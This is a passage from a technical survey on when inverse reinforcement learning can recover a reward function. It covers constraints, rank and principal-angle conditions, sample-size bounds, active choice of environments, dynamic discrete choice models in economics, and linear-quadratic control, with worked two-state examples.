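The last row is unusual because an agent without a regulariser randomises only to make full use of the limit. An observer unaware of the limit would mistake this for indifference, because an unconstrained maximiser randomises only between equally good actions. The multiplier equals the whole gap, and subtracting it leaves the reward (0, 0). The equivalence with an unconstrained agent therefore goes only one way here, because the constrained policy is optimal for this corrected reward but so is every other policy, including those that break the limit.

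A limit can also make a preference look weaker in the two-state example. Suppose the agent starts in state 0 and may spend at most 54% of its discounted time in state 1. It then heads for state 1 60% of the time instead of 71%. An unconstrained agent that values state 1 at 0.45 instead of 1 would do the same, so we can't tell from behaviour in this environment whether the agent is constrained or values state 1 less.

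### Rank tests with constraints

To adapt the rank tests, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the constraint costs in a matrix Ψ, with one column for each limit, and place it beside E − γP. As before, let the columns of F be the known features from which the observer builds the reward. If the regulariser is steep and strictly convex and

rank [F, E − γP, Ψ] = rank F + rank [E − γP, Ψ],

then the observer can recover the reward exactly.

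The equation means that zero is the only combination of the features that lies in the space spanned by U and the constraint costs. That space contains the difference between any two rewards that explain the same behaviour. If the constant vector is a combination of the features, the equation does not hold, but the observer can still recover the reward up to a constant when the two sides differ by exactly 1.

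In the two-state example with limited time in state 1, Ψ is (0, 1, 0, 1), and the matrix [E − γP, Ψ] has rank 3. If the agent's only possible motive is to be in state 1, the single feature is also (0, 1, 0, 1). Adding it leaves the rank at 3 instead of raising it to 4, so the test fails. If the only possible motive is a taste for action b, the feature is (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding it raises the rank to 4, so the observer can recover the strength of this taste despite the limit.

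The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It treats every limit as binding, although a limit that the agent doesn't reach has no effect on which rewards fit. It also considers changes of any size in either direction along Ψᵢ, although the theorem allows only those that keep the coefficient of Ψᵢ nonnegative. An observer who has seen the expert can leave out the columns for limits that aren't binding, and the condition may then hold.

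More experts help only if the limits affect them differently. If a limit with cost Ψ and multiplier ξ is binding, the reward r + tΨ fits the behaviour for every t ≥ −ξ. If limits on the same cost bind for several experts, every t ≥ −ξ_min fits them all, where ξ_min is the smallest of their multipliers, so adding more such experts cannot determine t. One expert whose limit is not binding can determine t, provided that Ψ does not lie in the shaping subspace for that expert's environment. In the one-state example, a limit of 0.75 shows that the gap is at least 1.10, and a limit of 0.85 shows that it is at least 1.73. A limit of 0.9 does not bind, because the agent stops at 0.88 without it, and this reveals that the gap is 2.

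### A grid with two restricted areas

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their conditions on a grid of 36 squares. Each of the four moves succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring square. The expert is entropy-regularised and receives a reward of 0.5 in two squares and nothing elsewhere. It may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas.

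The experiment gave the algorithms the expert's exact occupancy measure and compared two classes of reward. One class has a separate weight for each of the 20 boundary squares and is zero inside, while the other has a separate weight for all 36 squares. Only the smaller class passes the rank test. The larger class includes the constant vector and the constraint costs, so raising the reward of every square in a restricted area by the same amount need not change the expert's behaviour.

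For each class, they recovered one reward with a method that accounts for the limits and another with a method that ignores them. They then computed the best policy for each recovered reward, first with the original limits and then without any. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between the policy's occupancy measure and that of an agent with the true reward, and it can be at most 2. The last column shows how much worse the policy scores under the true reward.

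| Method | Weights | Error with limits | Error without limits | Loss of score without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes limits | boundary | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 | almost 0 |
| Includes limits | all squares | 0.000002 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores limits | boundary | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Ignores limits | all squares | 0.0093 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Among the methods that ignore the limits, the one with 36 weights fits the original behaviour about ten times better than the one with weights only on the boundary, but it loses twice as much score when the limits are removed. It can reproduce the expert's avoidance of the restricted areas by giving their squares low reward, so the resulting agent still avoids them when it no longer has to. The method with weights only on the boundary is less able to imitate the limits in this way, so it fits worse.

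The method that includes the limits made only a small error with all 36 weights, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Rewards with much higher values in the restricted areas fit the expert equally well, and the algorithm happened to return a better one. The experiment covers one grid and one reward, and the only change it makes to the environment is removing the limits.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) also ask whether an observer can absorb constraints into the reward. Methods that infer constraints separately solve three nested optimisation problems, so a single corrected reward would be simpler to learn. Yue and colleagues report a trade-off between this simplicity and how well the result generalises. Such a trade-off should arise because the correction ξΨ has the right size only for the environment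 and limit under which the expert acted. When either changes, the multiplier usually changes too.

### When nobody knows the limits

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the costs and thresholds. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most methods for learning constraints assume instead that the reward is known, and that inferring the reward and constraints together can greatly increase the ambiguity.

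The theorem implies that if the observer allows for even one unknown cost limit of arbitrary form, every reward function explains every policy of an entropy-regularised agent. To see why, let μ be the agent's behaviour and r' any reward. Define the cost as Ψ = r' − ∇f(μ) and set the limit at ⟨Ψ, μ⟩, the average cost of the observed behaviour. If Ψ is in U, r' already explains the behaviour without a limit. Otherwise, μ is optimal for r' under this limit, with a multiplier of 1. In the one-state example, the policy (1/4, 3/4) also fits an agent with rewards 5 and 0 that strongly prefers the first action but may take it at most a quarter of the time.

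Learning anything about the reward therefore requires either data from more agents or assumptions about the form of the constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that experts with different preferences share the same constraints. Its algorithm groups the experts' trajectories, uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find reward weights for each group, and looks for constraints shared by all the groups.

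A shared limit can leave a recognisable pattern in agents' behaviour. Without a limit, agents with gaps of 2, 3 and 5 would take the second action 88%, 95% and 99% of the time, but under a limit of 3/4 they all take it exactly 75% of the time. If agents that differ in their other choices agree so precisely on this one, a shared limit is a more plausible explanation than identical preferences, although the equations allow both. It also remains hard to tell a constraint from a dislike that all the experts share.

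*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes an approach that does not try to separate the two. Finding the right set among all combinations of potential constraints is intractable, according to the paper, so the approach looks for a policy that makes the demonstrations likely without trying to identify the constraints behind them.

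*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses convexity. If several demonstrations respect a set of linear limits, so does every weighted average of their occupancy measures, whatever the limits and the demonstrators' rewards are. The paper proves that its method guarantees safe behaviour, and that learning a reward and then maximising it without constraints can't. The unregularised agent with a limit of 3/4 illustrates the second point, because a policy that always takes the second action is optimal for the corrected reward (0, 0) but breaks the limit.

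## How far does a recovered objective carry over when behaviour is known only from samples?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. A real observer has a finite number of recordings, so the estimated policy is slightly wrong, and so is any reward computed from it. How well the recovered reward carries over to another environment then depends on how much a small error in the fit can grow when someone uses the reward there.

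### What exact transfer requires

With exact data, the rewards that fit the expert all lead to the right behaviour under every nearby transition law and every level of the safety limits if and only if they differ from the true reward only by a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for steep, strictly convex regularisers.

A constant reward change is harmless because it changes no choice under any transition law. To show that no other change is harmless under every nearby law, it is enough to pick two laws, arbitrarily close to the original, whose shaping subspaces share only the constant vectors. A reward change that is harmless under both laws lies in both subspaces, so it must be constant. Therefore, if the reward may be any function of state and action, one expert is never enough when there is more than one state.

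This result treats any difference in behaviour, however small, as a failure. Suppose every action in the two-state example now fails 10% of the time and leaves the agent where it is. The agent that values state 1 (t = 0) picks the action aimed at state 1 with probability 0.709, and the agent that likes particular moves (t = 1) does so with probability 0.711. An observer who confuses the two agents fails the exact test, even though their prediction of this probability is off by only about 0.002.

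Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) therefore allow a tolerance. They call a recovered reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each environment, the best policy for the recovered reward scores within ε of the highest possible score, with both scores measured under the true reward.

### Why the rank test is fragile

The rank condition for two experts has the opposite weakness, because it can hold when the data are nearly useless. Almost any small disturbance raises the rank of a matrix that lacks full rank. If an observer estimates the transition probabilities of two identical environments from separate samples, the estimates will differ slightly, and the matrix [E − γP₁, E − γP₂] built from them will almost certainly satisfy the condition even though the true matrix does not.

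Rolland and colleagues guard against this by requiring a margin when the transition matrices are estimates. If the largest singular value of the error is e, no singular value of the matrix can change by more than e. The true matrix therefore has rank 2n − 1 if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds e. For the two-state example and its swapped version, the singular values are 2, 1.8, 0.2 and 0, so the conclusion holds whenever e is less than 0.2.

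Cao and colleagues advise comparing the largest singular value with the second smallest, which gives a ratio of 10 here. But the second smallest value, 0.2, comes from the constant vector and does not depend on how much the two environments differ. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 increases the ratio to 100, even though the environments then complement each other slightly better.

Even when the observer knows the transition probabilities exactly, the policies are still estimates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how badly this can go with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and an entropy-regularised agent that receives 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0:

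- In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does.
- In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β.

The rank condition holds for every β > 0. Suppose the observer recovers the reversed reward, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. This reward fits the first expert perfectly, since an agent without influence chooses at random regardless of its reward. It also nearly fits the second expert. With β = 0.01, the true agent avoids the special action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, while an agent with the reversed reward would avoid it about 49.8% of the time. The observer would need about 50,000 decisions in state 0 to reduce the standard error to half that gap.

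In a third environment, state 1 is permanent, and in state 0 one action stays while the other moves to state 1. The true agent leaves state 0 with probability 0.79, but an agent with the reversed reward leaves with probability 0.04. If both starting states are equally likely, the second policy loses about 4.81 out of a best possible score of 16.2. With β = 0.01, the second expert falls short of the best score under the reversed reward by only about 0.0001, so the error grows more than 40,000-fold. (The published formula for the third environment places the choice in state 1 instead of state 0. The loss would then be only about 1.1, whereas the version described here gives 4.81.)

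### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank with principal angles, which measure how much two subspaces differ in direction. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to all the pairs already chosen, so there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles.

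For two shaping subspaces with the same n and m, the first angle is always zero because both contain the constant vector. The second angle is zero exactly when they share another direction, so the rank condition holds exactly when the second angle is positive. Unlike the rank, this angle also measures how far the condition is from failing. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities change the sines of the angles at most in proportion to the size of the errors.

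In the two-state example, each shaping subspace is a plane, and we can find the second angle by hand. The vector in each plane that is perpendicular to the constant vector comes from v = (1, −1):

- original environment: (0.1, −0.1, 1.9, −1.9)
- swapped environment: (1.9, −1.9, 0.1, −0.1)

Their inner product is 0.76 and each has squared length 7.24, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.76/7.24 ≈ 0.105 and the angle is about 84 degrees. For two experts in the original environment with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, the angle is only about 15 degrees. In the example with the reversed reward, the angle is 0.37 degrees when β = 0.01.

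### Two experts and any new environment

The main theorem on two experts concerns a recovered reward under which each expert scores within ε̂ of the best possible score. It assumes a steep regulariser and a minimum share of time spent in every state. The proof has three steps.

1. Let d be the length of the difference between the recovered and true rewards after removing its component in an environment's shaping subspace. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss from confusing the two rewards in that environment lies between σd²/2 and d²/(2η). Here η measures how strongly the regulariser curves, and σ how strongly behaviour responds to a change in reward. A shortfall of at most ε̂ thus means that d is at most √(2ε̂/σ) in both experts' environments.
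2. The error in the reward is now close to both shaping subspaces. Apart from the constant, it lies where two strips of half-width √(2ε̂/σ) overlap. If the strips cross at an angle θ₂, the far corner of the overlap is at distance √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2) from the centre.
3. Removing a shaping component can only shorten the error, so this distance also bounds d in any new environment. The upper bound from the first step turns it into a loss.

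The result is that the recovered reward is ε-transferable to every transition law, with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The angle enters through the factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2), which is about 100,000 in the example with the reversed reward. The table gives this factor for three ways of supplementing the original two-state environment. The last column, calculated separately, gives the number of decisions in the second setting needed to reduce the standard error of t to 0.1, assuming that the observer knows the first policy exactly, the true value of t is 0, and λ = 1.

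| Second setting | Second angle | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped actions | 84° | 2.2 | 150 |
| Discount factor 0 | 42° | 7.8 | 490 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 15° | 56 | 2,700 |

The theorem assumes that both experts have the same discount factor. Slowing down the environment has the same effect as lowering the discount factor, so the last two rows are equivalent to settings that meet this assumption. All three settings pass the rank test, but the last needs about 18 times as many observations as the first.

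For more than two experts, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the largest second angle found in any pair, and they warn that the bound may be loose. It can even be infinite when the experts together determine the reward. This happens in Rolland and colleagues' three-state environment, where two discount factors are too few to determine the reward but three are enough, because every pair of experts has a second angle of zero.

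### One expert and nearby environments

With one expert, similarity between environments becomes an advantage. Let D be the largest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible, and let θ_max be the largest principal angle between the expert's environment and the new one. The recovered reward then transfers with a loss of at most

(2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max).

More data reduces the first term in the maximum but does not change the second, which reflects the hidden shaping component. The second term is small when the new environment is similar to the old one, because sin θ_max is at most γ/(1 − γ) × √(n/m) times the largest singular value of the difference between the two transition matrices.

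In the two-state example, the environment in which actions fail 10% of the time is at an angle of only 0.31 degrees to the original, which is why the two candidate agents behaved almost identically there. The swapped environment is at 84 degrees to the original, so a second observation of the agent there is very informative, but a reward learned from the original alone is very unreliable there.

A guarantee for transfer to one particular environment can hold under a weaker condition than similarity everywhere. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Hao and colleagues derived a finite-sample guarantee in 2026 for transfer from one environment to a given second one. The guarantee holds if the expert's data cover the situations that arise in the second environment.

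### How pessimistic the constants are

To turn the theorem for two experts into numbers, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out η and σ for two steep regularisers. Write H = 1/(1 − γ), let R be the largest possible reward in absolute value, and let ν be the smallest discounted share of time that any policy spends in any state. For Shannon entropy, the usual entropy bonus, the loss in a new environment is at most

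ε = 2H²D n m^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ) ε̂ / (ν²λ sin²(θ₂/2)).

For Tsallis-1/2 entropy, which uses square roots of the probabilities instead of logarithms, it is at most

ε = 4√2 H⁵D n m² (2R/λ + 3√m)³ ε̂ / (ν²λ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The exponential in the first formula comes from rare actions. An entropy-regularised agent may take a bad action with probability exponentially small in the reward at stake, and its behaviour then hardly responds to further changes in that reward. Under Tsallis-1/2 entropy, probabilities fall only polynomially, so the observer sees bad actions more often. A smaller λ makes both bounds worse.

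In the two-state example and its swapped version, with λ = 1, rewards between −1 and 1, and both starting states equally likely, H = 10, R = 1, D = 4 and ν = 0.05. The factor between ε̂ and ε is then about 3 × 10¹⁸ for Shannon entropy and 4 × 10¹² for Tsallis-1/2. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 with Shannon entropy, the observer would need to fit both experts to within about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which no sample could achieve. Yet by the calculation in the table, a few hundred decisions are enough to tell the candidate rewards apart. The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether its constants can be improved. The theorem does establish that the error depends on the angle and not just the rank.

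### A windy grid

The algorithm looks for a reward that minimises the shortfall of all the experts from the best possible score. At each step, it computes the best policy for the current reward in every expert's environment. It then raises the reward of state-action pairs that the experts visit more often than these policies do, and lowers the reward of those they visit less often. With K experts, the number of recordings needed from each expert to reach a shortfall of ε̂ grows like K/ε̂², and the number of steps grows like K²/ε̂².

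The experiment used a grid where wind pushes the agent one square further with probability β. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. β ranged from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations from 10³ to 10⁶, with ten repetitions of each combination. The experiment then tested the recovered reward in two new environments, a grid with a south wind and a windless grid where each action had the effect that a different action had before.

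Stronger wind increased the second principal angle between the experts' environments. As the angle grew, the recovered reward came closer to the true one, and policies trained on it did better in both new environments. At wind strength β = 0.01, the two experts act in almost the same grid, so the second adds little information, even though the rank condition does not depend on the size of the difference. The experiment agrees with the predicted ordering but does not test the constants.

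### How the error shrinks with more data

If the aim is only to behave well in the expert's own environment, moderate amounts of data are enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards built from d features whose values are at most R in size, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within ε of the expert's average score per step if the observer has

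N = (32R²/ε²) log(2d/δ)

trajectories of sufficient length. For four features with R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 16,000 trajectories of about 42 steps. Reducing ε by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many.

In May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a faster rate for entropy-regularised agents in tasks of fixed length. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with true weights θ and estimated weights θ̂. Let 𝓗 be the Hessian of the agent's best achievable score at θ, the same matrix whose null space contains the hidden reward changes. After n trajectories, the error satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

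(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ𝓗(θ̂ − θ) ≤ d*/n.

The effective dimension d* measures the variation in the recorded feature totals relative to the curvature 𝓗. If transitions are deterministic and the model of the expert is correct, d* = λd. Reducing the error tenfold then takes ten times as many trajectories instead of a hundred times as many.

The improvement comes from the shape of the fitting criterion. The criterion depends on the data only through the average feature totals of the recorded trajectories, so sampling noise changes its slope but not its curvature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the curvature also changes slowly near the true weights, so the minimum moves by roughly the noise divided by the curvature. Noise in an average shrinks like 1/√n, so the squared error shrinks like 1/n. They also prove that, in the deterministic case, no method can improve on λd/n by more than a constant factor,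 even if given the approximate true weights in advance. Unlike the results on two experts, the new bound does not require every policy to visit every state.

The bound weights each error by its effect on behaviour in the observed environment, so it is a strong result for imitation but a weaker one for transfer. In the version of the two-state example with probabilities 0.501 and 0.499, where the reward in state 1 barely affects behaviour, the bound allows the squared error in that reward to be 250,000 times larger than in the original. The bound does not limit errors along directions in the null space.

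When transitions are random, the effective dimension of the method can exceed λd. Maximum likelihood might avoid this problem, but its fitting criterion is then no longer convex, so the search for the best fit can get stuck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not know whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible rate in this setting. Their paper contains no experiments.

### Converging to the wrong reward

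An estimator can converge quickly to a reward that is not useful, as with the least-squares method that Belomestny and colleagues published in December 2025. They estimate the policy by penalised maximum likelihood from one long recording of an expert in an endless task, then take the logarithm of this estimate and subtract the part that lies in the shaping subspace. The result is the reward with the smallest mean square among those that fit the policy.

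This last step cannot amplify errors, because a perpendicular projection never makes a vector longer. If the class of candidate policies contains the expert's policy and has limited complexity, the squared error of the reward shrinks at a rate of τ/N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the length of the recording and τ is the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

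For continuous states with q coordinates, if the action values have smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives they have), the squared error shrinks like N^(−2s/(2s+q)). Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this exponent. With s = 2, halving the squared error takes about three times as much data when q = 2 and about eleven times as much when q = 10.

Another version of the result is for an observer who does not know the transition probabilities. It needs a second recording of the expert, and one term of its error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 when γ = 0.9.

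All of these errors are distances from the least-squares reward, not from the true one, so in the two-state example even an infinite recording would lead to the wrong prediction for the swapped environment.

### Teaching with several environments

Since more data from one environment cannot remove the hidden directions, two papers from 2026 cover how to choose environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, from July, considers a teacher who knows the true reward and tries to convey it with as few examples as possible. The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or stop one early. Each of these yields inequalities on the feature weights, because the paper assumes the teacher makes no mistakes.

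The method lists every inequality that a training environment could provide. It picks environments greedily, each time taking the one that adds the most new inequalities, and then picks examples within them in the same way. The paper tests it on grids of 36 squares and on grids with lava, where the weights penalise distance from the goal, touching lava, being next to it and each step taken. Each domain has 50 environments with the same reward weights, and the teacher never uses ten of these environments.

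On the ordinary grids, rewards learned from the chosen examples caused no loss in the ten unseen environments, whichever kind of feedback the teacher gave. On the lava grids, the loss was close to zero. Examples drawn at random under the same budget led to higher losses in both domains. The method needed few environments. With demonstrations, it used 4.3 ordinary grids and 5.5 lava grids on average. With early stops, which carry less information, it used 5.8 and 12.0.

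These numbers show how little evidence can be enough when a teacher selects it well. But the teacher uses the true reward to choose the examples, so an observer who doesn't know that reward might not find them.

### Choosing where to watch next

An observer without that knowledge has to choose environments while still learning the reward. In November 2026, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave the first such method with a guarantee on the number of demonstrations. The observer has a finite set of environments and knows their transition probabilities. In each round it picks an environment and receives m trajectories from an entropy-regularised expert.

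The method again measures information with the Hessian 𝓗. The sum of the Hessians of the environments visited so far shows which reward directions the data constrain. The observer next visits the environment whose Hessian is largest relative to this sum, because behaviour there depends most on directions that are still uncertain. The Hessians depend on the unknown reward, so the observer first visits all the environments in turn until the reward estimate is reliable enough to calculate them.

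After n rounds, the worst loss in any environment of the set is at most of order d*d_U/(nm), up to logarithmic factors, where d_U is the number of reward dimensions that at least one environment reveals. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. If the observer kept visiting them in turn, the paper's bound would contain that number in place of d_U, so active choice has the better guarantee when there are more environments than revealed dimensions.

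For an environment outside the set, the bound has an additional term. This term measures how strongly behaviour there depends on directions that no environment in the set reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The observer could choose among a set of ten environments and received 100 trajectories in total. In one kind of set, all pairs of environments had similarly large principal angles. In the other, some environments were nearly interchangeable and others were isolated. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100.

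| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| All environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments are evenly diverse, variety matters more than active selection. Visiting them in turn reduces the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and actively choosing which to visit reduces it only slightly further, to 2.86. In the uneven set, where many visits would be redundant, actively choosing lowers the loss by about a third compared with visiting the environments in turn.

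The last two rows bear on the main argument for learning rewards. A reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than a copy of the expert's policy. The reward contains an arbitrary hidden component, and an agent in a new environment acts on it as if it were a real preference.

The method did best without the first phase, although the guarantee requires it. The same happened in a test with 100 mazes of 49 squares, where an agent could earn a reward by waiting at one of three goals. Choosing mazes actively from the start took 20 trajectories to reach the loss that visiting them in turn reached with 100. With a first phase, active choice caught up after about 60 trajectories.

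It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that cannot reach a goal wanders at random through the open squares, so the observer can infer that none of those squares is worth more than another. The observer can't infer this from a recording of the expert walking straight to a goal, because a small reward along the way could explain part of the route.

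## Do the same conditions hold in economics, continuous control, games and language models?

Economists have long studied the entropy-regularised agent under a different description. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent sees a random shock ε(a) for every action before each decision, then takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The observer never sees the shocks, so the choices look random even though the agent doesn't randomise. John Rust used such a model in 1987 to study when to replace bus engines.

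If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale λ, the agent's choice probabilities and the expected value of its best option follow the same formulas as for the entropy-regularised agent. Kang proves for λ = 1 that the two models produce data with the same distribution, so an observer can't tell from recorded behaviour whether an agent randomises or responds to things the observer can't see. The identifiability results therefore hold for both models.

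In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller inverted the choice formula to recover the difference between two actions' values from the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) then showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that if the observer fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future value of one reference action, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data. Any other choice of these quantities also allows a perfect fit, so the data cannot determine which choice is correct. Their proof covers two periods, but the argument for an endless task is short.

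### Setting one action's reward to zero

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. Let b be that action, and let r_b and log π_b list its rewards and log-probabilities over the states. The policy formula for b is

λ log π_b = r_b + γP_b v − v, so v = (I − γP_b)⁻¹(r_b − λ log π_b).

The inverse exists for the same reason that E − γP has full rank. Once r_b is fixed, the observer knows v, and the policy formula gives the reward of every other action. The assumption supplies n numbers, one for each hidden dimension, so it fixes even the additive constant.

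In the two-state example, setting b's reward to zero gives v(0) ≈ 7.68 and v(1) ≈ 8.15, and action a's reward is −0.474 in state 0 and 0.474 in state 1. This is the point t ≈ 0.53 on the line of fitting rewards. Setting a's reward to zero instead gives t = 10. The last two columns give the probability of heading for state 1.

| Assumption | Reward for (0,a), (1,a), (0,b), (1,b) | Original environment | Swapped environment |
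|---|---|---|---|
| none (true reward) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| b earns zero | −0.474, 0.474, 0, 0 | 0.711 | 0.488 |
| a earns zero | 0, 0, 9, −9 | 0.711 | 0.00000004 |

Two economists who chose different reference actions would fit the same data perfectly, but both would wrongly predict the agent's behaviour after the swap. One would predict a 50% chance that the agent heads for state 0, and the other would predict near certainty.

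Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and not a restriction. That is right for one-off choices, where subtracting b's reward from every action in a state doesn't change what the agent chooses. In a sequential task, the assumption doesn't limit which policies the model can explain, but it excludes some rewards, including the true one here. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* notes that data can't refute the assumption without further restrictions.

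Sometimes there is a good reason for the assumption. According to *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021), Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and that running a new engine costs nothing. The first assumption makes the reward for replacement equal in every state, which identifies all rewards up to a constant, and the second fixes the constant. But if an old engine's resale value depends on its mileage, the replacement cost does too, and the recovered running costs are wrong.

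### Predictions that survive the wrong reward

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that behaviour does determine the difference in value between always taking one action and always taking another. In the two-state example, an agent in state 0 earns nothing if it always takes a, and 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74 in total if it always takes b. The reward function that sets b to zero preserves this difference, because always taking a then earns −0.474 at every step, which adds up to −4.74, and always taking b earns nothing.

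Some predictions depend only on such differences. If a government adds a known amount g to the reward, every fitting reward r + u becomes r + g + u, and the shaping term u still doesn't affect behaviour because the transitions are the same. In the two-state example, a subsidy of 0.5 for being in state 0 lowers the probability of heading for state 1 to 61%, whichever fitting reward the observer uses. All fitting rewards also give the same prediction when an action is removed, if the states and the other actions' transitions stay the same.

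An observer can, however, mispredict the effect of a percentage change in reward. Suppose a policy doubles the agent's reward for action b. An observer who has set that reward to zero predicts no effect, but under the true reward, the probability that the agent leaves state 1 rises from 29% to 45%.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that all rewards that fit the behaviour give the same prediction after a change in the transition probabilities if and only if the change leaves the matrix (I − γP_a)(I − γP_b)⁻¹ the same for every action a. This is the earlier condition that both environments have the same shaping subspace, because a shaping term's entries for action b can be any vector x, and its entries for action a are then this matrix times x.

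Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a firm that decides whether to enter or leave a market. An economist has to fix the firm's running costs, entry costs or equipment scrap value, usually by setting one to zero. If the economist wrongly sets running costs to zero, the estimated profits are too high, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values must also be too high to explain why the firm doesn't enter more often. The model then overestimates how much a percentage subsidy for entry will increase turnover. If the economist sets the scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost can be negative. A percentage subsidy then makes entry more expensive in the model, and the predicted change in turnover can have the wrong sign.

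Their second case uses real data on American farmland. An earlier model of farmers' planting decisions had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead used the resale price of land to measure the value function, which is the only thing an observer needs besides the policy. This let them test the zeros, which they rejected. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but they predict opposite effects from a fertiliser tax. A weakness of the test is that it assumes land prices reflect what the land is worth to the farmers in the model.

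When a prediction depends on the choice of reward, an observer can report a range instead of a number. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues do this in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* because only a narrow set of predictions has a single answer. The width of the range depends on what else the observer assumes.

### Continuous control

Kalman's question from 1964 was about systems whose states and actions are real numbers, such as a position and a push. If the reward could be any function of these, the ambiguity would be infinite-dimensional, because the observer could choose any function as the value function. Cao and colleagues consider a one-dimensional system with a quadratic reward, where only a few coefficients stay hidden. The state follows

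s' = μ₀ + μ_s s + μ_a a + (σ₀ + σ_s s + σ_a a)Z,

where Z is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward has six coefficients, for s², sa, a², s, a and a constant. An entropy-regularised agent then draws its action from a normal distribution with mean k₁s + k₂ and a fixed variance. Its behaviour supplies three numbers, so three of the six dimensions remain hidden.

To find them, write the value function as v(s) = β₂s² + β₁s + β₀. The expected value of s'² is the squared mean plus the variance, so v(s) − γE[v(s')] equals

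β₂[s² − γ(μ₀ + μ_s s + μ_a a)² − γ(σ₀ + σ_s s + σ_a a)²] + β₁[s − γ(μ₀ + μ_s s + μ_a a)] + (1 − γ)β₀.

Collecting terms, β₂ changes the coefficients of s², sa and a² by −β₂x₂, and β₁ changes those of s and a by −β₁x₁, where

x₂ = (γ(μ_s² + σ_s²) − 1, 2γ(μ_sμ_a + σ_sσ_a), γ(μ_a² + σ_a²)) and x₁ = (γμ_s − 1, γμ_a).

β₂ also shifts the coefficients of s and a, and β₀ affects only the constant. The published version of x₁ has γμ_s + 1 instead of γμ_s − 1, which is a sign error.

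In the system s' = s + a + Z with γ = 0.9, an agent with reward −s² − a² wants to be near zero but dislikes effort. On average it chooses a = −0.588s. An agent with reward −2.43(a + 0.588s)² behaves identically, but it doesn't care where it ends up and only wants its action to equal −0.588s. These agents differ in the same way as the two in the two-state example.

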